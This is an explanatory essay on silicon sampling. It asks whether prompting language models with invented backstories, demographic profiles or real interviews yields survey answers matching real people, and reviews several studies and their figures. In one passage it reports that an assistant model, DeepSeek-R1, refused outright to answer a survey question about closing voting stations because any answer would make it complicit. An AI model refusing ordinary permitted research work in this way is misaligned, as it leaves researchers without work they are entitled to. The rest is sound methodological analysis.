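# Whether conditioning a model on a fictional life history makes its stated values those of a real person

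## What a life-history prompt is and what would count as matching a real person

A large language model is a computer program that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict how a passage continues. People wrote most of that text, so the model can continue a passage in many different voices. Social scientists, pollsters and market researchers now use this ability to produce survey answers without asking anyone. They give the model a description of a person followed by a survey question, and record what it writes as that person's answer. Doing this for many described people is called silicon sampling. In a life-history prompt, the description is a life story told in the first person, which researchers call a backstory.

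*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) prints a typical life-history prompt. It opens with the request "Tell me about yourself," followed by a reply from someone in their sixties who grew up poor in the backwoods and remembers breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk, and a mother who could not resist cheap roses on the day before payday. After a story like this, the researchers add a question from a real opinion survey, for instance whether a decline in the share of Americans belonging to an organized religion is good or bad for society, with five options from "very good" to "very bad". The model continues the text by choosing one. If it chooses "somewhat bad", the researchers record that as the respondent's opinion and keep the question and answer in the prompt for the next question. After a few thousand backstories,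 the data file looks much like one from an ordinary survey.

Nobody ate those breakfasts, though. A language model wrote the story too.

### Why researchers want simulated respondents

*Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) presents a free platform on which a user writes a questionnaire, picks a target population from 35,000 stored backstories, selects a model and views the results in a chart. The researchers built it because surveys are expensive, fewer people agree to take part than used to, and some groups are hard to reach. They intend it for testing surveys before human participants take them, and they state that it does not replace those participants.

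The polling company Gallup has similar hopes. Starting in fall 2025, about 1,000 members of its American panel gave in-depth interviews. Gallup and Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers, used the interviews to build a simulation of each member. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter write that Gallup might use the simulations to test questionnaire items in advance, explore new concepts cheaply, and model the responses of people whom interviewers seldom reach. They rule out using them for Gallup's published estimates of public opinion.

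CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management* describes how the American pharmacy company queries simulations of its customers, also built with Simile's technology, to compare messages, products and prices before launch. Before the launch of a national pet-prescription service, the company's researchers asked simulated pet owners about their motives and then tested six concepts on them.

Academic researchers also want to estimate how values and attitudes are distributed across whole populations. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, compared simulated answers to 42 questions with the European Social Survey's results for 30 countries. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, used the same survey, which asks about personal values and views on immigration, redistribution, religion and trust. If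 simulation worked at this scale, a researcher could map opinion in places and on subjects that no survey has covered. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) describes another use, which is answering "what if" questions such as how people would react to a public health message or an economic shock.

Some pollsters refuse to use simulated respondents. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation, says the center interviews only real people. Some of her reasons are scientific and could weaken as models improve. She also argues that a poll exists to give the public a voice. On this view, even an accurate guess at what people would have said is not the same as people saying it themselves, so better models would not remove the objection.

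### Whose life is in the prompt

The simplest description of a respondent is a profile, a list of attributes such as age, sex, education and party. Yu and colleagues give the example "Respond as if you are a 35-year-old Hispanic woman." Some authors also use the word "backstory" for a profile written out in sentences, which has the form of a story but contains only attributes. Wang, for example, uses it for the descriptions that an early experiment drew from American election surveys.

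A life story proper can come from three places, and the difference decides what anyone can check.

A life-history prompt may be a backstory that a language model invented and that describes no real person. Researchers must then infer even the narrator's age or party. Yu and colleagues include the story in a prompt, ask the model demographic questions about the narrator, and store the answers as probabilities. For example, a story might be 70 percent likely to belong to a woman and 40 percent likely to belong to a Democrat.

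A life-history prompt may be an invented backstory that researchers have paired with a real survey respondent. They either look for a story whose inferred demographics resemble the respondent's or have a model write one to fit. When they do this for every respondent, the simulated sample has roughly the same demographic make-up as the human sample, which allows a fair comparison. The story resembles the respondent only in demographics. The respondent did not live the childhood it describes, and a quite different childhood with the same age, race and education attached would have served as well.

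The life history may instead be a real person's own account of their life and views, given in an interview or a questionnaire. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults and built a separate simulation from each person's words. (Joon Sung Park, the first author, is also chief executive of Simile.) Whenever a researcher queries one of these simulations, the prompt includes the person's interview transcript and an instruction to imitate them. A digital twin is a simulation that draws on one real person's data and is meant to answer as that person. An agent bank is a stored collection of digital twins that can be asked new questions, such as Gallup's thousand simulated panel members.

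Of the three, only the participant's own account lets researchers check a single answer against a real person. They keep some of the participant's answers out of the prompt, ask the simulation those questions and compare. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) includes this test in its definition of a digital persona, which is whatever text a model receives in order to answer held-out questions for one specific respondent. An invented backstory can't be tested this way. If the narrator with the powdered milk calls the decline of organized religion somewhat bad, no real person can confirm that answer. Pairing the backstory with a real respondent doesn't solve the problem, because a mismatch between their answers would show only that two people of the same age, race and education disagree, as such people often do.

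A profile taken from a real respondent's file describes that respondent, so a researcher can compare the model's answers with the respondent's one by one, as Suchecki and Florès do. But the profile describes everyone else with the same attributes equally well, and the prompt doesn't specify which of them the model should answer as.

### Base models and assistants

The effect of a life story may also depend on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it continues a bitter reminiscence bitterly and a devout one devoutly. An instruction-tuned model, such as a familiar chatbot, has had further training, often on human ratings of its replies, to follow instructions and behave as a helpful assistant. Moon and colleagues work mainly with base models because they believe this further training replaces the many voices of the original text with one agreeable voice. Park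 and colleagues use Claude Opus 5.5, and Suchecki and Florès use Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, all commercial models trained as assistants. Where these studies seem to disagree about life stories, the difference may come partly from the models they used.

### Four standards for "those of a real person"

Someone who claims that a model's stated values are those of a real person could mean any of four things:

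1. Distribution: the simulated group divides over each question as the human group does.
2. Coherence: the answers of one simulated respondent fit together as a human's do.
3. Individual prediction: the simulation gives the answers that a particular, named person gives.
4. Persistence: the simulated answers stay the same when that person's stay the same, and change when that person's change.

The Wasserstein distance is a common measure of how much two distributions of answers differ. It is how far, on average, the answers in one distribution must move to match the other, so identical distributions have a distance of zero. Suppose the human and simulated answers to a five-option question match, except that a tenth of the simulated respondents chose "somewhat bad" instead of "very bad". Moving that tenth by one option would make the distributions identical, so the distance is 0.1 steps.

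Coherence concerns how answers to different questions are related. Among real people, for example, views on immigration correlate to some degree with trust in parliament. Moon and colleagues calculate the correlation between every pair of questions, once for the humans and once for the simulated respondents. Their correlation error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of correlations. Because it measures the whole sample, it can be low even when a few simulated respondents hold combinations of views that no human would.

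Simulated respondents can match the distribution of answers to each question and still lack coherence. Suppose people split evenly on two yes-or-no questions, and the same half says yes to both. Simulated respondents who answered each question by coin toss would reproduce both splits, but their answers to one question would be unrelated to their answers to the other.

Coherence also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about individuals. If we shuffled the names on a thousand people's completed questionnaires, every distribution and every correlation between answers would stay the same, but hardly anyone's name would be on their own answers. An invented population could in principle reproduce those same distributions and correlations without matching any particular real person.

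People do not always answer the same question the same way twice, because they misread it, had no firm opinion, or have changed their minds. Park and colleagues therefore asked their participants the same questions again after two weeks. The share of answers that stayed the same, called the test-retest agreement, is a more sensible target for predicting individual answers than perfect accuracy. Dividing a simulation's accuracy by this share gives its normalized accuracy. The modal-answer baseline is the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone. If 60 percent of people choose the most common answer and people repeat their own answers 80 percent of the time, this baseline has a normalized accuracy of 0.75, without using any information about individuals. Because the baseline predicts no differences between people, many researchers also report an individual-level correlation,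 which measures whether differences between simulated respondents track differences between the people they represent.

The same example shows that meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting another. On a question that splits 60 to 40, guessing "yes" for everyone gets most individuals right but the distribution badly wrong. Park and colleagues warn that their own simulations could likewise predict each person well and still understate how much people vary.

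Testing persistence requires repeated measurement, ideally with a panel, in which the same people answer in several rounds, or waves. A digital twin can fail this test in two ways. Its answers may vary on matters where the person's views are stable, or it may keep giving the views the person held at the interview after a job loss or a war has changed their mind. A two-week retest does little to expose the second failure. Marlar and Ritter write that Gallup plans to measure how quickly predictions deteriorate if the simulations aren't updated as the world changes.

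How much of this a user needs depends on the purpose. A company choosing between two slogans can manage with roughly correct distributions. But CVS Health also writes that simulation lets organizations "consult customers even when they are not directly reachable". Consulting a customer means learning what that customer thinks, which requires individual prediction and, if the interview is old, persistence.

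### Two opposing views

Researchers disagree about which of these standards a description in a prompt can meet. Moon and colleagues argue that a rich life story, even an invented one, is enough to make a model answer in a consistent human voice. Suchecki and Florès argue that the model gives answers typical of someone with the attributes in the profile, rather than those of the particular person. A model that did so could still get many group averages right, so matching those averages doesn't show which view is correct. Simulations built from people's own accounts, such as those of Park and colleagues, help to test whether a model gets closer to an individual when the prompt contains more about that person.

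## The view that an invented life story draws out a human voice

The case for invented backstories rests on the fact that a model's training text had hundreds of millions of authors. Moon and colleagues reason that a prompt containing only an opinion question gets an answer that blends those authors' voices. Adding a description to the prompt makes some authors more likely than others. "I am over 65" fits a huge number of them. A page about a hungry childhood, a mother's love of roses and a neighborhood the narrator never left fits far fewer, and those few may share an outlook that the page doesn't state.

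On this view, an invented life story can draw out a human voice if it resembles what some real people write, even if nobody has lived that life, because the model learned from those people's writing how someone like that would continue.

### The early experiment with GPT-3

Silicon sampling got its name from an early experiment with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. At the time, most discussions of bias in such models treated it as a single slant that engineers should correct. The researchers proposed instead that a model contains many biases, for and against every group, and that a suitable prompt selects among them. They hoped to find a property they called algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model's output mirror those in a range of human groups.

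The researchers wrote a short first-person profile of each participant in several American surveys and had GPT-3 continue the text. One survey had asked people for four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans, so GPT-3 did the same. The researchers then showed 7,675 lists from both sources to 2,873 recruits, who judged 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's to be written by people.

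The experiment also introduced a correction on which later methods depend. People who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters, so a model left to itself will speak too often for some groups. Suppose, though, that the model knows how each kind of person votes and is wrong only about how common each kind is. Researchers can then take the mixture of people from a representative survey and average the model's answers over it:

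P(vote) = sum over all profiles of P(vote given profile) × P(profile in the real survey)

The second factor comes from real data, but the first comes entirely from the model, so the result is only as good as the model's response to the description in the prompt.

The researchers limited their claim to groups and wrote that this kind of fidelity does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual. Even the claim about groups remains in doubt with much newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares a quick and a slow way of generating silicon samples with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The quick way did as well or better, but both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human samples.

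### Why a story should do more than a list

Moon and colleagues think the description is partly at fault. A profile lists a few attributes, but the way people tell a story also reveals their personality, mood and beliefs, often without their meaning to. A long narrative therefore constrains the model's answers on matters that no demographic question covers.

*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) adds Dan McAdams's theory of narrative identity, from personality psychology. According to the theory, people make sense of their lives by constructing an "internalized and evolving story of the self", which joins the remembered past to the present and the expected future. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that the story constructs the self rather than only explaining one that already exists. If so, a prompt with a life story would give the model something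 close to what makes a person who they are, while a profile gives only facts about them.

The theory concerns a story that someone has lived by and revised for decades, and it does not follow that a few pages of text would have the same effect on a language model. Researchers can still test the prediction that longer and more coherent stories should make the model's answers more human. The theory could also be used to argue against invented life stories. If a person's story makes them who they are, then simulating them would seem to require their own story, and a stranger's or an invented one would produce somebody else.

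### How Anthology turns stories into a sample

Moon and colleagues call their method Anthology. It has four steps.

The first step is to write the stories. The researchers gave davinci-002, a base model from OpenAI, an open-ended request to talk about itself, which produced about 10,000 backstories. The full version of the request also includes questions about the narrator's age, where they grew up, what events shaped them and what they enjoy. The researchers kept the wording simple because academic language produces better-educated narrators.

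They also argue that a model can be trusted to write the life stories as well as answer questions based on them. If a model can answer a new question in keeping with a story, it should also be able to write the story's next sentence and, by repeating that step, the whole story. But if both tasks rely on the same ability, they share its faults. If the model misrepresents how poor rural people think, that error would shape both the story and the answers, and nothing in the story would correct it.

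The second step is to estimate each narrator's demographics, since few stories mention everything a pollster wants to know. OpenAI's GPT-4o first searches each story for an explicit statement of age, income or education. If it finds none, the researchers add a question about the missing trait to the story and have Llama 3, a base model from Meta, answer it 40 times. For race, gender and party, they always use Llama 3's answers. If 28 of the 40 answers are "female", they put the probability that the narrator is a woman at 70 percent.

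The third step matches stories to the people who took the real survey. For each pairing of a human respondent with a story, the researchers calculate a weight, which is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's traits:

weight = P(same age group) × P(same education) × P(same income) × …

Take two respondents and two stories, and only two traits. Respondent A is over 65 and finished high school. Respondent B is over 65 and has a college degree. The narrator of story 1 is 90 percent likely to be over 65, 60 percent likely to have stopped at high school and 40 percent likely to have a degree. For story 2 the figures are 50, 70 and 30 percent. The weights are:

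| | Story 1 | Story 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| Respondent B | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |

Greedy matching gives each respondent the story with the highest weight, so both A and B get story 1. Maximum weight matching can use each story only once and picks the arrangement with the largest total weight. Giving A story 1 and B story 2 yields 0.54 + 0.15 = 0.69. The reverse yields 0.35 + 0.36 = 0.71, so A gets story 2 even though story 1 fits A better.

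The actual procedure uses five traits (age, income, education, race and gender), plus party for the survey on politics. It multiplies the probabilities of a match on each trait, so a narrator who is 80 percent likely to share each of the five with a respondent gets a weight of only 0.33. Multiplying also treats the traits as independent, although the income a model gives a narrator surely depends on the education it gives them.

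In the last step, the researchers append the matched respondent's actual traits to the story and ask the survey questions one at a time, keeping all earlier questions and answers in the prompt. They randomly reverse the order of the answer options, as Pew does for its human respondents. In the example, greedy matching would use story 1 for the survey twice, once with a high school education appended and once with a college degree.

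### What the three Pew surveys showed

Moon and colleagues tested Anthology on three surveys from Pew's American Trends Panel: Wave 34 (2018) on food and biomedical issues, Wave 92 (2021) on political attitudes, and Wave 99 (2021) on artificial intelligence and human enhancement. They used six to eight questions from each and about 2,500 human respondents.

For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions using two kinds of profile: a short biography assembled by rule from the respondent's traits, and a list of demographic questions with the respondent's answers. They also tried backstories that an instruction-tuned model wrote to fit a respondent's traits. Since every prompt states those traits, the difference in results between a profile and a backstory shows what the narrative adds.

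The researchers estimated how closely two samples of real people match by randomly splitting the human respondents into halves, measuring the distance between the halves, and averaging over 100 splits. No simulation can reasonably be expected to score below this average. The table gives average Wasserstein distances for two base models, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B. Lower numbers mean a closer match to the human answers.

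| Prompt | Llama, food | Llama, politics | Llama, technology | Mixtral, food | Mixtral, politics | Mixtral, technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile as short biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Profile as questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Backstory written to order | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.302 | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.215 |
| Free backstory, one-to-one match | 0.229 | 0.337 | 0.327 | 0.257 | 0.408 | 0.353 |
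| Free backstory, greedy match | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama, the greedily matched backstories come closest to the human answers in all three surveys, but the gains are small compared with the gap that remains. On the food survey, the better profile scores 0.238, which is 0.181 above the human floor, and the backstories reduce that gap by 0.011, or about 6 percent. The reduction is 14 percent on the politics survey and 4 percent on the technology survey.

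Mixtral's results are mixed. Free backstories beat both profiles on the food survey, but on politics the plain biography comes closer than any backstory. On technology, the biography (0.237) beats the free backstories (0.320 at best) and loses only to the backstories written to order. Moon and colleagues write that Anthology consistently outperforms the other methods on every measure, which is inconsistent with their own numbers. A fairer reading is that adding a life story usually helped one base model a little and helped the other on some subjects.

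The results are similar for correlation errors, which measure how far the relationships between answers to different questions differ from those among humans. On the food survey, Llama's error falls from 1.107 with the better profile to 1.070 with greedily matched backstories, against a human floor of 0.418. On the technology survey, the two errors are nearly equal, at 0.767 and 0.765. Mixtral's error falls on food and technology but rises on politics.

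The abstract reports larger gains, of up to 18 percent in matching human answers and 27 percent in consistency, but the body of the paper bases both figures on a different comparison. On the food survey with Llama, the researchers compared greedy matching with random matching, in which they attached respondents' traits to stories picked without regard to fit. Greedy matching reduced the distance from 0.270 to 0.227 and the correlation error from 1.362 to 1.070. These differences are about 18 and 27 percent if divided by the smaller number, but 16 and 21 percent if measured in the usual way, as reductions from the random result. Both conditions used backstories, so the figures measure the value of choosing a suitable story over an unsuitable one, not the value of having a story.

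Random matching's result of 0.270 is worse than that of either profile without a story, so a life story that clashes with the stated traits does harm. The model therefore evidently uses the narrative, as the theory requires. But the benefit depends on the story agreeing with the respondent's demographics, so much of what the story contributes may be a longer restatement of the same attributes. Even a suitable story did not always have an advantage. With Mixtral, random matching gave a slightly lower correlation error (0.814) than greedy matching (0.851).

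The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of prompt. When Moon and colleagues repeated the food survey with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-70B, the distance for greedily matched backstories rose from 0.227 to 0.413. That increase is about 17 times the improvement from using backstories instead of the better profile. For GPT-3.5, which is also instruction-tuned, a plain biography gave a smaller distance (0.414) than the backstories (0.443). These results fit Moon and colleagues' belief that assistant training leaves a model with a single voice.

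### Answering as a member or as an outsider imagines one

Matching answers about food or religion has a weakness as a test of voice, because people outside a group often know roughly what its members think. Someone who has never met a committed Republican can still guess how one would answer a question on taxes, and a model could do well in the same way, using an outsider's picture of each group. Kang and colleagues call this shallow binding. In deep binding, the model answers as a member of the group would, even on questions where an outsider would answer differently.

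According to Kang and colleagues' summary, a 2025 article by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson found that models prompted with an explicit demographic label tend to mirror how outsiders talk about that group. This is direct evidence against the view that demographic profiles draw out a human voice, and it may also count against Anthology, whose prompts end with a list of such labels.

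To tell deep from shallow binding, researchers need questions on which members and outsiders disagree. American party politics supplies plenty, and Kang and colleagues took three existing surveys from it:

- In a 2022 Pew survey, Americans rated Democrats and Republicans on morality, intelligence, honesty, diligence and open-mindedness. The hostility gap is the difference between the ratings a party gets from its own members and from its opponents.
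- Braley and colleagues asked partisans in 2021 whether they would support undemocratic acts, such as reducing the number of voting stations in towns that favor the other party, and whether most people in the other party would. The subversion gap is the difference between what opponents expect of a party and what its members say about themselves.
- Moore-Berg and colleagues asked partisans in 2018 how warmly they felt toward each party and how warmly they thought the other side felt. The meta-perception gap measures how far people exaggerate the other side's feelings. It is positive when they exaggerate.

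The second survey shows most clearly why such gaps are useful. Republicans overestimate how willing Democrats are to bend the rules. If a model played a Democrat as Republicans imagine one, the simulated Democrat would be too willing to bend them, and the gap between Democrats' reputation and their self-report would shrink.

### Interviews in place of short stories

Kang and colleagues also made the backstories much longer, about 2,100 words on average. A base model rarely writes a long, coherent life story from a single request, so they had it answer ten interview questions from the American Voices Project, an oral history project based at Stanford. The questions begin with the story of the narrator's life and go on to turning points, friends, neighborhood, daily routine, political views, race, health, vaccination and mental health. The model answers each question with the earlier questions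 and answers in its prompt.

Base models lose coherence over texts this long. A narrator who grew up in California may later claim to have always lived in another state, and the text may break off into a credit for sound effects or a piece of web page code. Anthology relied on people to remove such stories. Kang and colleagues instead used a second model, Google's Gemini 2.0, to check each answer. When it rejected a faulty one, the base model tried again. This made it practical to produce about 41,000 interviews, which the researchers matched one-to-one with the human respondents.

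They used five base models to compare these interviews with profiles and with Anthology's shorter stories. The results for Llama-3.1-70B show the pattern. Each pair lists the number for Democrats first and Republicans second. Numbers closer to the human row are better.

| Prompt | Hostility gap | Subversion gap | Meta-perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.630 / 1.606 | 0.445 / 0.398 | 1.091 / 1.182 |
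| Profile as questions and answers | 0.229 / 0.227 | 0.147 / 0.136 | −1.415 / −0.770 |
| Anthology backstory | 0.384 / 0.822 | 0.158 / 0.152 | 0.102 / 0.721 |
| Interview backstory | 0.758 / 1.016 | 0.193 / 0.158 | 0.234 / 1.006 |
| GPT-4o reasoning about an interview | 1.262 / 1.489 | 0.460 / 0.499 | −0.171 / 0.408 |

In the last column, Llama's simulated partisans with only a profile believed that the other side viewed the parties more favorably than it actually did, the reverse of the human error. With either kind of backstory, they erred in the same direction as humans, and interviews came closer to the size of the human error. This is better evidence for the view than any of the Pew results on food or technology, because the story changed what kind of mistake the simulated respondents made about other people.

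But the partisans Llama simulated were still much milder than real ones. On the hostility and subversion measures, even the interview prompt produced only 40 to 63 percent of the gap found among humans.

Results from other models are mixed. Mixtral with interviews reproduced the meta-perception gaps almost exactly, at 1.093 and 1.145. But its simulated Democrats' answers were hardly closer to the human distribution than those from the best profile prompt (a distance of 0.170 against 0.171), so a model can match the average gap without matching the answers behind it. Qwen2-72B, a Chinese base model, came near the human subversion gaps with interviews (0.381 and 0.374), but a plain biography did nearly as well (0.361 and 0.365), so most of its apparent depth did not require a life story. On hostility among Democrats, the same model did better with Anthology's short stories (0.824) than with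 the interviews (0.702).

The GPT-4o row uses the prompting method of Park and colleagues, but with an invented interview in place of their participants' own accounts. GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, read the interview, wrote notes on it as an expert political scientist might, and then reasoned step by step about how the interviewee would answer. The row therefore doesn't show how well a model can answer from a real person's own account. The comparison is between a base model that continues an interview and an assistant that analyzes one.

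The assistant often does better on average gaps, but worse when Kang and colleagues take the spread of answers into account. They report each gap as an effect size called Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups. For Democrats, GPT-4o's subversion gap of 0.460 is close to the human gap of 0.445, but its effect size is 3.604, compared with 1.887 for humans. Since the gaps are so similar, the simulated answers must be only about half as spread out as the human ones, clustering around those of a typical Democrat. GPT-4o also rarely chose extreme answers such as "a lot more immoral".

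The base models with interviews err in the other direction. Llama's effect sizes for hostility are 0.815 and 1.128, compared with 2.208 and 2.263 for humans. Its simulated partisans differ too little between the parties and somewhat too much within them. Someone seeking many voices may prefer this error, but the results are still far from those of the people in Pew's sample.

### What in the interview does the work

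Narrative identity theory predicts that longer and more coherent stories work better, and Kang and colleagues tested both predictions on the meta-perception survey with a single base model, Mistral-Small. They shortened the interview to five, two and one questions, which reduced the average length from 2,107 words to 1,481, 887 and 598. Longer interviews brought the answers closer to the human distribution. Removing unfit answers with the critic cut the distance from that distribution by 41 percent for Democrats and 54 percent for Republicans. Increasing the number of stories from 2,500 to 41,000 also helped, presumably because a larger pool contains a better match for each respondent.

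These results fit the theory, but they also fit simpler explanations. One of the ten interview questions is about the narrator's political views, and another is about race. The prompt may therefore contain a full paragraph of political opinion when the model rates Democrats and Republicans, whereas a profile contains one word for the party. If the researchers shortened the interview by dropping questions from the end, the versions with five questions or fewer also lost the one about politics. The full interview's advantage could then come mostly from the stated opinions rather than from the details about childhood, friends and neighborhood. The experiment did not include a profile with the same opinions added as a list, which would help settle this.

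The critic's success is also hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues present it as evidence that a consistent account of a single person matters. But the six instructions they print for the critic cover remarks by other speakers, computer code, editorial notes, stray questions, irrelevant answers and text that isn't a person speaking about themselves. None covers answers that contradict earlier ones. In one of the example interviews, a narrator from India later refers to "white men like myself", which is possible but odd. Much of the improvement may therefore come from removing bad text, which would help a model whether or not a consistent account of one person matters.

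Kang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 87 percent in Wasserstein distance without saying which results they compared. In the three partisan surveys, the largest reduction is 81 percent, from 0.163 with a question-and-answer profile to 0.031 with an interview, for Democrats simulated with Qwen2.5-72B. Anthology's distance in the same test is 0.058, which is 87 percent more than 0.031. If the reported figure comes from this comparison, the smaller number is again the denominator, and the interviews reduced Anthology's distance by 47 percent. That would still be a substantial gain, and more relevant to the theory than a gain over a bare profile.

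Interviews also helped on subjects without much party conflict. On Pew's food survey, Qwen2.5-72B had a distance of 0.047 with interviews, 0.078 with a question-and-answer profile and 0.083 with Anthology's shorter stories. On the technology survey, the figures were 0.019, 0.076 and 0.057. Both interview results are lower than the floors that Moon and colleagues found between two halves of the human sample, 0.057 and 0.081, so the two papers evidently measured distance differently. Prompts can still be compared within one paper. Kang and colleagues give no floor for Wasserstein distance, so it is unknown how near the interviews came to the human limit.

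### A repeat on the public platform

Anamnesis, the survey platform of Yu and colleagues, gives further support. Two of its four authors also worked on both earlier papers, so this is a repeat by the same circle of researchers. They ran the three original Pew surveys again with the longer interview backstories and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Prompt | Food | Politics | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
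| Profile as short biography | 0.258 | 0.346 | 0.277 |
| Profile as questions and answers | 0.235 | 0.392 | 0.180 |
| Interview backstory, one-to-one match | 0.160 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Interview backstory, greedy match | 0.147 | 0.218 | 0.139 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

On the food survey, the backstories close about half of the gap between the better profile and the human floor, whereas Anthology's shorter stories had closed 6 percent with a much larger model. The order of work also differed, in that the simulated respondents answered the survey before the researchers matched them to human respondents. The stories therefore appear to have narrowed the gap without a respondent's traits appended to them, which makes it harder to attribute the result to those trait labels. The consistency results are more mixed. On technology, the correlation error is higher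 for the greedy match (1.352) than for the plain biography (1.229), but lower for the one-to-one match (1.026).

Yu and colleagues also tested taste in humor, using the *New Yorker* contest in which readers vote for the funniest caption to a cartoon. For each of 49 contests, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between two captions 20 times with backstories and 20 times with short demographic descriptions. Most of its choices matched the human favorite in 59.2 percent of contests with backstories and 51.0 percent with descriptions, which is about what guessing would achieve. With so few contests, this difference could be due to chance. But the share of individual choices that matched the human favorite rose from 52.0 percent with descriptions to 59.8 percent with backstories, an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

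A sense of humor is different from values, but here a life story moved Gemini 2.5 Flash toward human preferences even though it is an instruction-tuned model. Moon and colleagues consider such models completely unsuitable for writing life stories and too agreeable to answer from one. Perhaps a backstory fails to change an assistant model's answers mainly when the honest answer is unpleasant. Kang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, an assistant model, refused outright to answer the question about closing voting stations, on the grounds that any answer would make it complicit.

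### Groups without individuals

The design of these experiments only allows comparisons between one collection of answers and another. Suppose two women in Pew's sample have the same age group, income bracket, education and race. Each story has the same weight for both women, so greedy matching gives them the same story, and the researchers then append the same traits to it. If one woman thinks genetically modified food is dangerous and the other doesn't, nothing in the prompts reflects that disagreement, and any difference between the simulated answers comes from chance or from the order in which the prompt lists traits and options.

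One-to-one matching would give the women different stories, but nothing determines which woman gets which, because exchanging the stories leaves the total weight the same. The method never connects a woman's life to her own opinions.

The researchers who hold this view mostly accept its limits. Kang and colleagues state that they do not claim a backstory lets a model fully simulate a real individual. They aim to reproduce the distributions and gaps found in whole samples. Yu and colleagues assign each story only probable demographics, so a simulated respondent counts fractionally toward several categories and can, they say, represent "a small, demographically mixed group of people". A narrator who is 70 percent a woman and 40 percent a Democrat makes more sense as a summary of the people who might have written the story than as an individual.

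In these tests, "a human voice" can only mean a voice that real members of a group could plausibly have. That may be enough for testing a questionnaire or guessing how a population divides, and the longer interviews have brought some base models closer to it than profiles did. A story might call up the outlook of the kind of person who would tell it, as Moon and colleagues believe. Or the model might use the story as a long, vivid profile, inferring age, class and party from it and then giving the answer it associates with them. Either process would bring the simulated group closer to the human one, so the improvement doesn't show which is happening.

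## The view that the model answers the profile and not the person

Suchecki and Florès tested whether a model answers as a person or works from the attributes in its prompt. They built each simulated respondent from one real person's survey file and compared the model's answers with that person's. They conclude that the models gave the answer typical of a profile far more consistently than real people with that profile do. They call this over-determination.

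### The two parts of a human answer

Suchecki and Florès's example profile describes a 47-year-old woman in a small Polish town. She has 14 years of education and a paid job, copes on her household's income, and describes following rules as "like me". Many women fit this description. Their average answer to a question about trust in other people, for example, is the predictable part of each woman's answer, because anyone who knew how such women tend to answer could work it out from the profile. The individual part is the difference between that average and one woman's own answer. It comes from her past, her mood that day, how she reads the question and everything else the profile leaves out.

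answer = predictable part + individual part

Researchers who use silicon sampling often assume, without stating it, that the model answers like someone picked at random from all the people who fit the profile. If it did, the profile and individual differences would each account for the same share of the variation in simulated answers as in human ones. The individual differences would belong to imaginary people, but the sample as a whole would vary as people do.

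Suchecki and Florès argue that the model supplies only a version of the predictable part of a person's answers. It may exaggerate or mute the differences between profiles, and it may push everyone's answers in the same direction. It would compare groups well, because that depends on the predictable part, but it would poorly reproduce individuals or the range of opinion among similar people. This would explain why some researchers find silicon samples accurate and others find them useless.

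### 14,000 people and their simulated counterparts

The researchers took 500 respondents from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey. Each profile listed 31 attributes: the country, nine circumstances such as age, education and health, and 21 personal values. The values came from a standard questionnaire on which people rate how much they resemble someone who, for instance, cares for nature or follows traditions. Each profile came entirely from the respondent's survey answers, and no model wrote or reworded any of it.

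Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions for every profile, on subjects including trust, immigration, redistribution, obedience, climate change and religion. Each question went into a fresh prompt that did not include the models' earlier answers.

To measure the predictable part, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts answers from the 31 attributes, and tested it on people they had left out of the fitting. They did this separately for the humans and for each model. The result, R², is the share of the variation in answers that the profile explains. Because simulated answers can vary more or less than human ones, the researchers also converted it to a human scale:

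explained variance = R² × (variance of simulated answers ÷ variance of human answers)

One question asks whether obedience is the most important value for children to learn. The profile explains 0.778 of the variance in Gemini's answers, compared with 0.228 of the variance in human answers. Gemini's answers also have 1.568 times the variance of human answers, so differences between profiles alone produce 1.22 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as all causes combined produce in human answers.

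The table gives averages over the 15 questions. The typical answer is the one that the regression fitted to humans predicts for a profile.

| | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of own variance explained by the profile (R²) | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Explained variance, in human units | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Unexplained variance, in human units | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
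| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.436 | 0.586 | 0.549 |
| Correlation with the matched person | | 0.279 | 0.259 |
| Effective dimensions of the 15 answers | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

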